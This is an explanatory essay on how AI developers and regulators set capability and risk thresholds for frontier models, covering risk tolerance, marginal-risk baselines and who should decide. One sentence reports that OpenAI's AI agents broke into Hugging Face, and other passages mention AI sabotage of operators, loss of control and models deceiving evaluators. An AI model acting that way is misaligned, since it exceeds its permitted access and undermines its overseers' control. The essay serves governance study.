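# Setting capability thresholds for AI systems: acceptable risk, participation, assessment and uncertainty

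## What a capability threshold is and what choosing one involves

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, closer scrutiny or a pause. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose ("frontier") models publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also state what the company will do when a model reaches one. Most frameworks cover a few very severe dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and AI systems that act harmfully on their own or speed up AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it. A developer compares each new model with its thresholds to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

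### One threshold, part by part

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The current wording, in version 3.4 (effective 8 July 2026), starts from a scenario in which a well-resourced team wants to develop a new kind of weapon whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but is stopped by a shortage of specialists who could take a new agent all the way from design through testing and formulation to release. Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds of these specialists in the world, and the team would have to recruit one.

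A model therefore reaches the threshold when it can replace the missing specialist, so that the team could do the whole job. Anthropic also ties the comparison to a date, giving the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the threshold would drift, because each new model would be compared with a world in which earlier models were already helping.

The test is the least settled part. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The tests appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, of November 2026, Anthropic had experts use the model on two research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, and graders assessed the reports. Developers cannot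 ask experts to build a weapon, so they use exercises like these as proxy tests, measurable tasks whose results stand in for the capability of concern. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the threshold, but objected that the company had not made clear what higher score would have triggered it. The objection seems right, because without a score set beforehand, the threshold is only a verbal description, and people have to interpret a borderline result after the model is finished.

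When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing safeguards to a wider set of uses. Those safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), special access for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer should make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unconditionally, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

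Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. Specialists at the company draft a risk report, and the two judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The decision needs explicit approval from those two bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. Here the baseline is the risk that rival models pose anyway.

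Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives an example of such a judgement. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, which puts it over a lower threshold in the same policy. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare specialist. It released the general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

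### What a threshold can measure

Anthropic's threshold describes an ability. A developer or regulator could instead limit the computation used to develop a model, or the risk the model poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these three kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). General-purpose models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total early in development. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, but both relationships are loose. *Thresholds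 for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, points out that better algorithms can produce a high-risk system with less computation than people once thought necessary. A compute limit can therefore miss a small dangerous model while requiring evaluators to examine many large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues and the Forum both conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

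A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Koessler and colleagues give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Risk is what people actually care about, and stating limits this way puts different dangers in the same unit, so a company can check whether it is tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Aviation and nuclear regulators already use numerical limits like this. Risk from AI is hard to estimate because there is little historical data, systems may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the outcome depends on how attackers, users and defenders behave. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

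Capability sits between computation and risk. Evaluators can test for it, if imperfectly, and it is more closely tied to harm than computation is. But it leaves out the circumstances around the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, who can get access, and how well prepared the rest of society is. A model has the same capabilities whether it is offered through a monitored service or as a free download, but the risks are very different. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies can rely more on the risk thresholds if risk estimates improve. This advice is still sensible because the obstacles to estimating risk remain.

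The Frontier Model Forum adds a fourth form, the outcome-based threshold. The developer names the outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum's example was Meta's February 2025 framework. Anthropic's current policy has a similar threshold for AI systems that might work against their operators, defined by the result of sabotage rather than by a particular skill.

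One example of a capability threshold is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, the higher of the framework's two levels. In *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at that level.

| Type | Form of the limit | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than a set number of operations | EU AI Act: 10²⁵ floating-point operations |
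| Capability | The model can do a certain thing | OpenAI: given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new security flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out attacks on them, with no human directing it throughout |
| Risk | Harm must not become more likely than a set amount | Anthropic, as a recommendation to the industry: attackers must not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe with a novel weapon |
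| Outcome | The model must not make a named result possible | Anthropic, also as a recommendation: no sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |

Neither the risk example nor the outcome example contains a number, so two careful readers could disagree about what "significantly" or "substantially" permits. A numerical limit would settle much of that disagreement.

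Unlike all of these, a red line is a capability or behaviour that someone treats as unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. Statements that sound like red lines often carry a condition. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI on AI systems improving themselves with full autonomy: "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". That allows going ahead once adequate safeguards exist, so it works as a threshold with a very demanding safeguard attached.

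### Two meanings of crossing a threshold

People use "capability threshold" in two senses, which Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes. An "enabling capability threshold" concerns whether a model could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" concerns whether the model is safe to release or train further, given the safeguards in place. Developers normally ask the second question only after answering yes to the first.

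The difference matters whenever a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold. Astra's abilities crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. The company's rules allow this, because reaching the level requires OpenAI to protect the model but does not by itself forbid its release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the lower level, "High", as abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as those that could open unprecedented new ones. The Decoder reported when the framework appeared that a High model needs safeguards before deployment and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Whether the safeguards suffice is a separate judgement, and usually the more contestable one, because a test of ability does not measure how well a filter will withstand a determined attacker.

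### Where the practice came from

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. That same month METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a primer on policies of this type. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic's original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

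The idea spread beyond a handful of companies in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Governments at the summit announced a similar intention. The commitments call for thresholds but let each company decide what to measure and where to set the limit. As Koessler and colleagues note, a company can define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. By June 2025 more than a dozen leading developers had published frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum had found that capability thresholds were the most common kind. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

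### The choices, in order

Whoever sets a threshold must first decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question about values that measuring a model cannot answer. Koessler and colleagues divide this question into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

For the most part, developers still decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, The Decoder reported in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also describes oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Koessler and colleagues regard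 regulators as the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, wrote in 2025 that the final answer requires "inclusive public discourse", thus accepting that developers should not settle the question alone.

The next step is to build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with probabilities where people can estimate them. The threshold's usefulness depends largely on whether this account is correct. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, rests on the claim that scarce expertise is the main barrier to building them. If the main barrier were equipment or materials, an AI model could replace the specialist without changing the danger much. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention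 to how likely this was, which can make thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

The risk model identifies a kind of ability, and the developer must then choose a level of it. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level when it significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a weapon that already exists, and the upper level when it can replace a world-leading specialist. Small changes of wording can move a level. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the upper one, saying that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern".

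After choosing the level, a developer chooses the test, including the result that will count as crossing the threshold, and then the margin. Tests can understate what a model can do and safeguards take time to build, so a developer may choose to act before it is sure the threshold has been crossed. OpenAI did this with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had them. Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it declared its separate threshold for AI-accelerated research met based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

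The last step is review, which has been frequent. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August 2026. The month before, the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At this pace, the threshold that applies when a model is released may differ from the one that applied when its training began.

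## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A developer that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it has worked out how much. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "risk tolerance" for the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly stated a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Developers instead set one implicitly when they choose how much protection to add, and outsiders can rarely tell what level of risk that choice amounts to. Some industries with longer experience of catastrophic accidents specify their risk tolerance as a written figure.

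### Limits in aviation and nuclear safety

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, a limit cited by Koessler and colleagues. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. Engineers can check a design against this limit by testing parts until they fail, measuring how often that happens and combining the results.

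UK nuclear safety uses two limits, which apply to the danger to people rather than the reliability of the machine. For a member of the public, an annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

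Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death each year. That is below the upper limit, so the plant may run, but if a better valve would halve the risk at modest cost, the operator must fit it. If halving the risk again would mean rebuilding the plant, the operator can argue against doing so because the cost is out of all proportion to the benefit. Two plants with the same risk can therefore face different requirements if only one of them can still reduce its risk cheaply.

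A limit on the risk to each person does not distinguish many small accidents from one enormous one. Regulators can make that distinction with a frequency–fatality diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents killing at least that many people occur, with both scales usually rising in multiples of ten. Two lines slope down from left to right, so larger accidents have to be rarer. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and risks between the lines must be reduced until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

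In a hypothetical example, the upper line might allow accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. If analysts estimate that a plant would have an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once in 20,000 years, that point lies above the line. The plant fails, even if its smaller accidents are rare enough to pass.

The slope of the line is a value judgement. In this example an accident with a hundred times more deaths must be a hundred times rarer, which gives every death the same weight however many people die together. A steeper line would reflect a particular aversion to very large disasters. Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers eventually state their tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This has the same effect as the first line, because it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to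 a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths, although plenty of people would accept one and refuse the other. The choice of slope matters more for AI than for most industries because safety frameworks mostly concern the very largest harms.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, sort combinations of likelihood and severity into bands instead of multiplying the two into a single number. In their example, people might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. The bands can be drawn to fit any attitude to large disasters, but somebody still has to decide where the boundaries go.

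### Four bases for a limit

To set a figure for acceptable risk, a regulator can ask experts, compare costs with benefits, borrow a limit from another industry, or look at the risks people already accept in daily life. It can also combine these approaches, which experts rated in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

Experts seem better placed to estimate a risk than to decide how much of it is acceptable. They can offer an opinion even where there are no accident records, which is the usual situation with AI, but knowing how likely a harm is gives them no special authority over how much of it other people should bear. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that tolerance for risk varies between sectors, institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that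 a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe in a poorer one. A panel of specialists from a few wealthy countries could estimate the probability of that damage well and still misjudge whether it is acceptable.

In cost–benefit analysis, the regulator measures the expected harms and gains in the same unit, usually money, and allows the activity if the gains are larger. This forces people to state what they are trading for what. Its weakness for AI is that both the harms and the gains are very uncertain. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to society and an attack using the model would cost $100 billion. The release is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is below 1%. If reasonable estimates of that chance run from 0.1% to 5%, the analysis can't show whether to allow the release.

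The benefits are no easier to estimate. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to help with medical breakthroughs, but doubt that anyone could predict how much a particular system would help to cure cancer. They also see no clear way to compare a rise in national income with lives lost in a terrorist attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that cost–benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings, and to harms that nobody can quantify. It mentions robust decision making, an alternative from climate and disaster planning in which planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well across them. This and similar methods remain largely untested for decisions about frontier AI.

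Risk limits from other industries are attractive because they already exist and societies have lived with them for decades. AI developers, researchers, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed using them as a precedent for AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, participants listed several obstacles: AI systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Novelty need not stop anyone from setting a limit, but checking compliance with it still requires known failure rates.

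Copying the figures raises two further difficulties. First, aviation counts risk by the flight-hour and nuclear regulators can assess a particular site, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A limit for each model would permit more total risk every time another company released one. Caputo and colleagues stress that society is accepting risk from all the companies together, whereas most discussion concerns each company's own process. Second, aviation's one-in-a-billion figure covers failures, while much of the concern about AI is that someone will misuse a system that works perfectly. Raman and colleagues note that, to prevent deliberate misuse in aviation, the FAA prioritises access control, staff screening and protection against unauthorised activity. Those measures, which have no probability attached, may be the more relevant precedent for AI.

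The remaining basis is the risk people accept in ordinary life, such as when they drive or have an operation. Caputo and colleagues suggest inferring this level of risk from people's behaviour or surveying those affected. Such evidence at least comes from the public. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it themselves, while someone harmed in an attack with an AI-designed weapon may never have used AI.

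Everyday risks are also mostly independent of each other. In a country of 60 million, if each person has a one in a million risk of death a year, about 60 people die separately each year. An event with a one in a million yearly chance of killing the whole population gives each person the same risk. A limit derived from everyday behaviour would treat the two cases alike, so for the largest harms a regulator would also need something like the frequency–fatality diagram.

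None of the four approaches gives a usable number for AI on its own, but precedents and everyday risks can still help check a developer's limit. If the limit implied far more danger to the public than a nuclear plant is allowed to pose, the developer would have to explain why.

### Benefits, costs and doubt

Choosing a risk limit, on whatever basis, also means settling the three trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues identify, which concern benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty.

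Published positions differ on how to treat benefits. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid intolerable risks. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. Caputo and colleagues think assessments should include benefits because blocking a system also has drawbacks, and they discuss whether benefits might justify releasing even a high-risk system. For now, though, they would focus on harm because nobody can yet measure benefits well enough to compare the two. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's 2025 framework paired risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that Anthropic weighed the two when defining its deployment standards.

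Part of this disagreement is about which region of the diagram people have in mind. In the UK nuclear scheme, an operator may use cost-benefit arguments in the middle region but not above the upper limit. Raman and colleagues defend an upper limit of this kind. Their position is appealing but incomplete without a probability. All capable models carry some chance of contributing to a disaster, so a rule that no benefit can justify that risk would forbid them all unless someone decides how likely the disaster must be for the rule to apply.

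The balance also varies between dangers. Raman and colleagues consider defensive uses more promising in cybersecurity than in biology, where they expect satisfactory defences to take longer to develop. New physical defences against chemical or biological attack usually take longer and cost more than software patches. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be right to set a firm limit earlier for chemical and biological weapons and to be more adaptive about cyberattacks.

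Because safeguards cost money, it matters whether a developer must keep adding them once a model is safe enough. Caputo and colleagues describe two regimes. Under a "risk budget", a developer can choose any combination of safeguards that brings the estimated risk down to an acceptable level. In their deliberately arbitrary example, a method of training a model to refuse requests makes it 10% harder to extract dangerous help and costs $500,000. The developer could instead use a cheaper method that works equally well, which gives companies a reason to invent better safeguards. Under the other regime, a regulator requires certain measures whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues' leading candidate is protection against the theft of model weights. They think requiring specific measures may be preferable while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost and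 safety.

ALARP differs from both in requiring an operator to keep reducing risk for as long as worthwhile improvements remain, whereas a company with a risk budget can stop once it is within the budget. This requirement seems useful for AI, where some safeguards are cheap, but it would need a rule about which costs count. A company that could count market share lost during a delay might call almost any delay impracticable.

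Suppose a limit allows a model to raise the yearly chance of some attack by one percentage point, and analysts estimate an increase of 0.5 points but think anything from 0.1 to 2 is plausible. The model passes if the developer uses the central estimate and fails if the developer uses the upper end of the range. Raman and colleagues describe a similar choice for experiments that measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from using AI. If the range includes the limit, they recommend a larger study to narrow the range.

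Using the upper end gives developers a reason to measure more carefully, because uncertainty counts against them. It will also hold back some harmless models because there is little evidence about them. Raman and colleagues accept this drawback and favour "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because the harms they have in mind are severe and research is too limited to justify waiting for better estimates. The argument is much weaker for harms that a developer could notice and reverse after release.

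### Absolute and marginal risk

All of this assumes agreement on whether to count the total risk, called absolute risk, or only the marginal risk that a model adds to a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to calculate marginal risk. Analysts first estimate how likely each step of an attack is without a language model, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. They then estimate the same steps with a model and take the difference.

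Koessler and colleagues add that the difference should be in absolute terms, because percentages mislead. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The main difficulty is choosing the baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack on a power grid is 1% without AI, and a rule lets each new model add up to 0.3 percentage points. Ten developers release models one after another, each a little more capable than the last, and each adds 0.2 points. Every model complies with the rule if it is compared with the one before, but together they raise the yearly chance to 3%.

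| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added to the risk just before release | Added to the risk without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Tenth | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

If each developer compares its model with the world just before release, all ten pass and the risk triples. If they compare with the world without AI, the second release breaks the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes these two kinds of baseline and notes that developers' policies do not consistently specify which one applies. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers have used an even wider range of baselines: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors'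 models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the total risk grow undetected.

There is nevertheless a good case for marginal risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what difference the release will make, which excludes harm that would happen anyway. If a model tells people only what they could find with a search engine, withholding it protects nobody. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the approach sensible in general and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. European transport regulation offers a precedent, requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Raman and colleagues criticize marginal risk but still recommend comparing models with tools such as internet search to identify substantial increases in risk.

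The second developer in the table could also fairly object that blocking its model would avoid 0.2 points of risk, exactly as much as blocking the first model, which passed. Without a fixed baseline, nobody is accountable for the total risk, but using one makes developers who happen to arrive late accountable for risk that earlier ones created.

Most of the criticism concerns comparisons with rivals. GovAI found that some safety frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that people who want to misuse a model will go to the competitor instead. That holds only while they can switch without losing anything. If the competitor strengthened its filters or withdrew its model, the weakened safeguards would start to add risk. Raman and colleagues observe that a company can quickly withdraw a model it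 hosts, but nobody can effectively recall a model after its weights have been published. They therefore reject using comparisons with earlier open-weight models to justify releasing another, a practice they call a slippery slope. They also argue on principle that an unmitigated danger elsewhere does not excuse adding a similar one.

Koessler and colleagues describe an even less stable version, in which companies also take into account the models they expect rivals to release. Each company could then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to do the same.

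The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk as a way of justifying unacceptable risks. It argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reader countered with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2% with all three and 96% with only two, so each developer can say that it adds just 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. The example undercuts the post's estimate but strengthens its complaint, since each developer's marginal risk is small only because the other two are so dangerous, and all three can use the same excuse.

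The danger of an AI system escaping its operators' control does not exist without advanced AI, so this risk may have no baseline. In that case, the first such system's marginal risk would equal its absolute risk.

A fixed baseline date, such as 2023 in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, prevents the upward drift within one company. Preventing it across the industry would also require a limit on total risk and someone who can see every company's contribution. Caputo and colleagues see this as a reason to standardise risk assessments, so that governments can understand the overall risk.

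### The case for and against numerical limits

The strongest reason to state limits as numbers is that people want to control risk, and a capability is only a stand-in for it. Caputo and colleagues also value the commitment involved, because whoever sets the level in advance has to say which risks are unacceptable before a finished model is ready for release.

Numbers also help to show how much protection a safeguard provides. If a filter cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%, a developer can judge whether that is enough and compare it with other ways of spending the money. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when companies set their thresholds by capability alone, because such thresholds are not directly connected to a scenario of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's criteria for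 acceptable risk as "vague and discretionary". In reply to the complaint that the science is too young, it argues that the developer will operate with some tolerance anyway and would do better to state it.

The first objection to numerical risk limits is that the estimates may be too uncertain to apply them. If competent analysts put the chance of a disaster anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000 falls within that range, and whether a system passes depends on which analyst the company listens to. Koessler and colleagues warned that a company has an incentive to prefer the low figure. Caputo and colleagues consider the error bars unacceptably large for some dangers. The severity of a loss of control, for example, is in their view very hard to estimate, and they doubt that damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment can be modelled in numbers at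 all. Raman and colleagues add that companies using only probabilistic methods might attend only to the dangers for which they can produce a meaningful probability. Participants at the Paris meeting also worried that an exact-looking probability can hide how far the limit rests on value judgements.

These are mainly objections to letting an estimate decide whether a company releases a model. They are weaker objections to stating a limit. A company can say how much risk it would accept before it can measure precisely whether a model complies, and outsiders can then dispute that limit. Koessler and colleagues take roughly this position. They argue that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds.

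Later work has modified this conclusion but not overturned it. Caputo and colleagues would rely more on numbers wherever the data allow. They single out cybersecurity, which has established methods, a record of attacks to serve as a baseline, and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect AI to cause minor damage to weakly defended systems before it causes major damage to well-defended ones, which would give analysts a chance to correct their models. This assumes that abilities grow gradually, and a large jump between two releases could remove the warning. Where numbers fail, they would have risk managers define levels by how far a described scenario of harm has come true, and use capabilities alone only if that fails too.

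Raman and colleagues are less willing to wait for good estimates. They recommend setting conservative thresholds now and combining several kinds of evidence where no single measure is reliable. Yet their own proposals show how hard it is to specify thresholds. Their sample threshold for misinformation has "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would set the threshold where a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. They define "substantial" as more than detectable, which rules out trivial effects but leaves a wide range for interpretation.

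Companies were still relying mainly on capability thresholds in April 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published their review. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express risk as a range of probabilities and financial losses, or with verbal ratings such as "moderate" or "critical". Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms. They also ask how to combine dangers as different as cyberattacks, weapons and discrimination into one judgement about a model, and whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They note that in aviation the FAA, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

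## Who takes part in setting thresholds, and how

Estimating a risk and deciding how much of it is acceptable call for different people, although AI developers mostly do both. Whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus is a factual question that a virologist can judge far better than most voters. But whoever decides how much extra risk of an epidemic a company may impose on people who never agreed to it needs legitimacy, meaning the right to make that decision.

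### Knowing the risk and having the right to impose it

The facts needed to set a threshold are spread across several groups. Developers know what their unreleased models can do and what each safeguard costs. Biologists and security specialists know which steps of an attack are hard, and intelligence agencies know something about who is attempting such attacks. Together, they can judge what a model can do and, more roughly, how likely it is to cause harm.

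Far more people would suffer the harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered judgements from more than 270 international experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, these experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Those who would be hurt therefore rely on others for protection, which gives them a claim to be heard on how much is enough.

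Elected governments have the best claim to represent the public, because voters can remove them. That claim is weaker for people in other countries. An engineered epidemic would spread to countries whose citizens could not vote for the government that set the threshold, and most countries have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Intergovernmental bodies can represent more of the people at risk, although voters have less control over them.

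Many decisions mix fact and value. The range of plausible estimates for a risk is a technical finding, but whether to act on its upper end depends on how much worse it would be to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it. Analysts who report only a middle figure make that choice for everyone else, perhaps without noticing.

It is also easy to pick the wrong experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. This suggests that "AI expert" is too broad a qualification. Someone who can design a better training method may know little about how a model could deceive its evaluators or how to make a pathogen. The survey does not show that the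 worried experts are right, since people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it.

### What experts said about who should decide

In a survey that ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds. The organisers invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 people who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Between 124 and 128 people rated each of the statements in the table.

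| Role | Who | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Giving input | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
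| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

Respondents were thus willing to hear from companies but firmly against letting them decide alone. They were nearly neutral about governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them. The panels they preferred would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The survey did not settle who would appoint the members or what would happen if they disagreed. These details matter because each company on a panel could veto a decision that required unanimous agreement, but a majority vote could overrule all of them.

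Survey respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). A developer collects the revenue from an early release but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. This incentive can affect a threshold even if nobody lies. For example, if one of two defensible wordings would delay a product by three months, staff have a reason to find the other more convincing.

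The only statement that scored higher was that people outside the company should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents also wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). To check whether a system had exceeded a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). These preferences are consistent, since outside checks are a natural response to a conflict of interest. Respondents agreed much less on what a limit should be based on. Expert opinion, precedents from other industries and cost–benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, and the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02.

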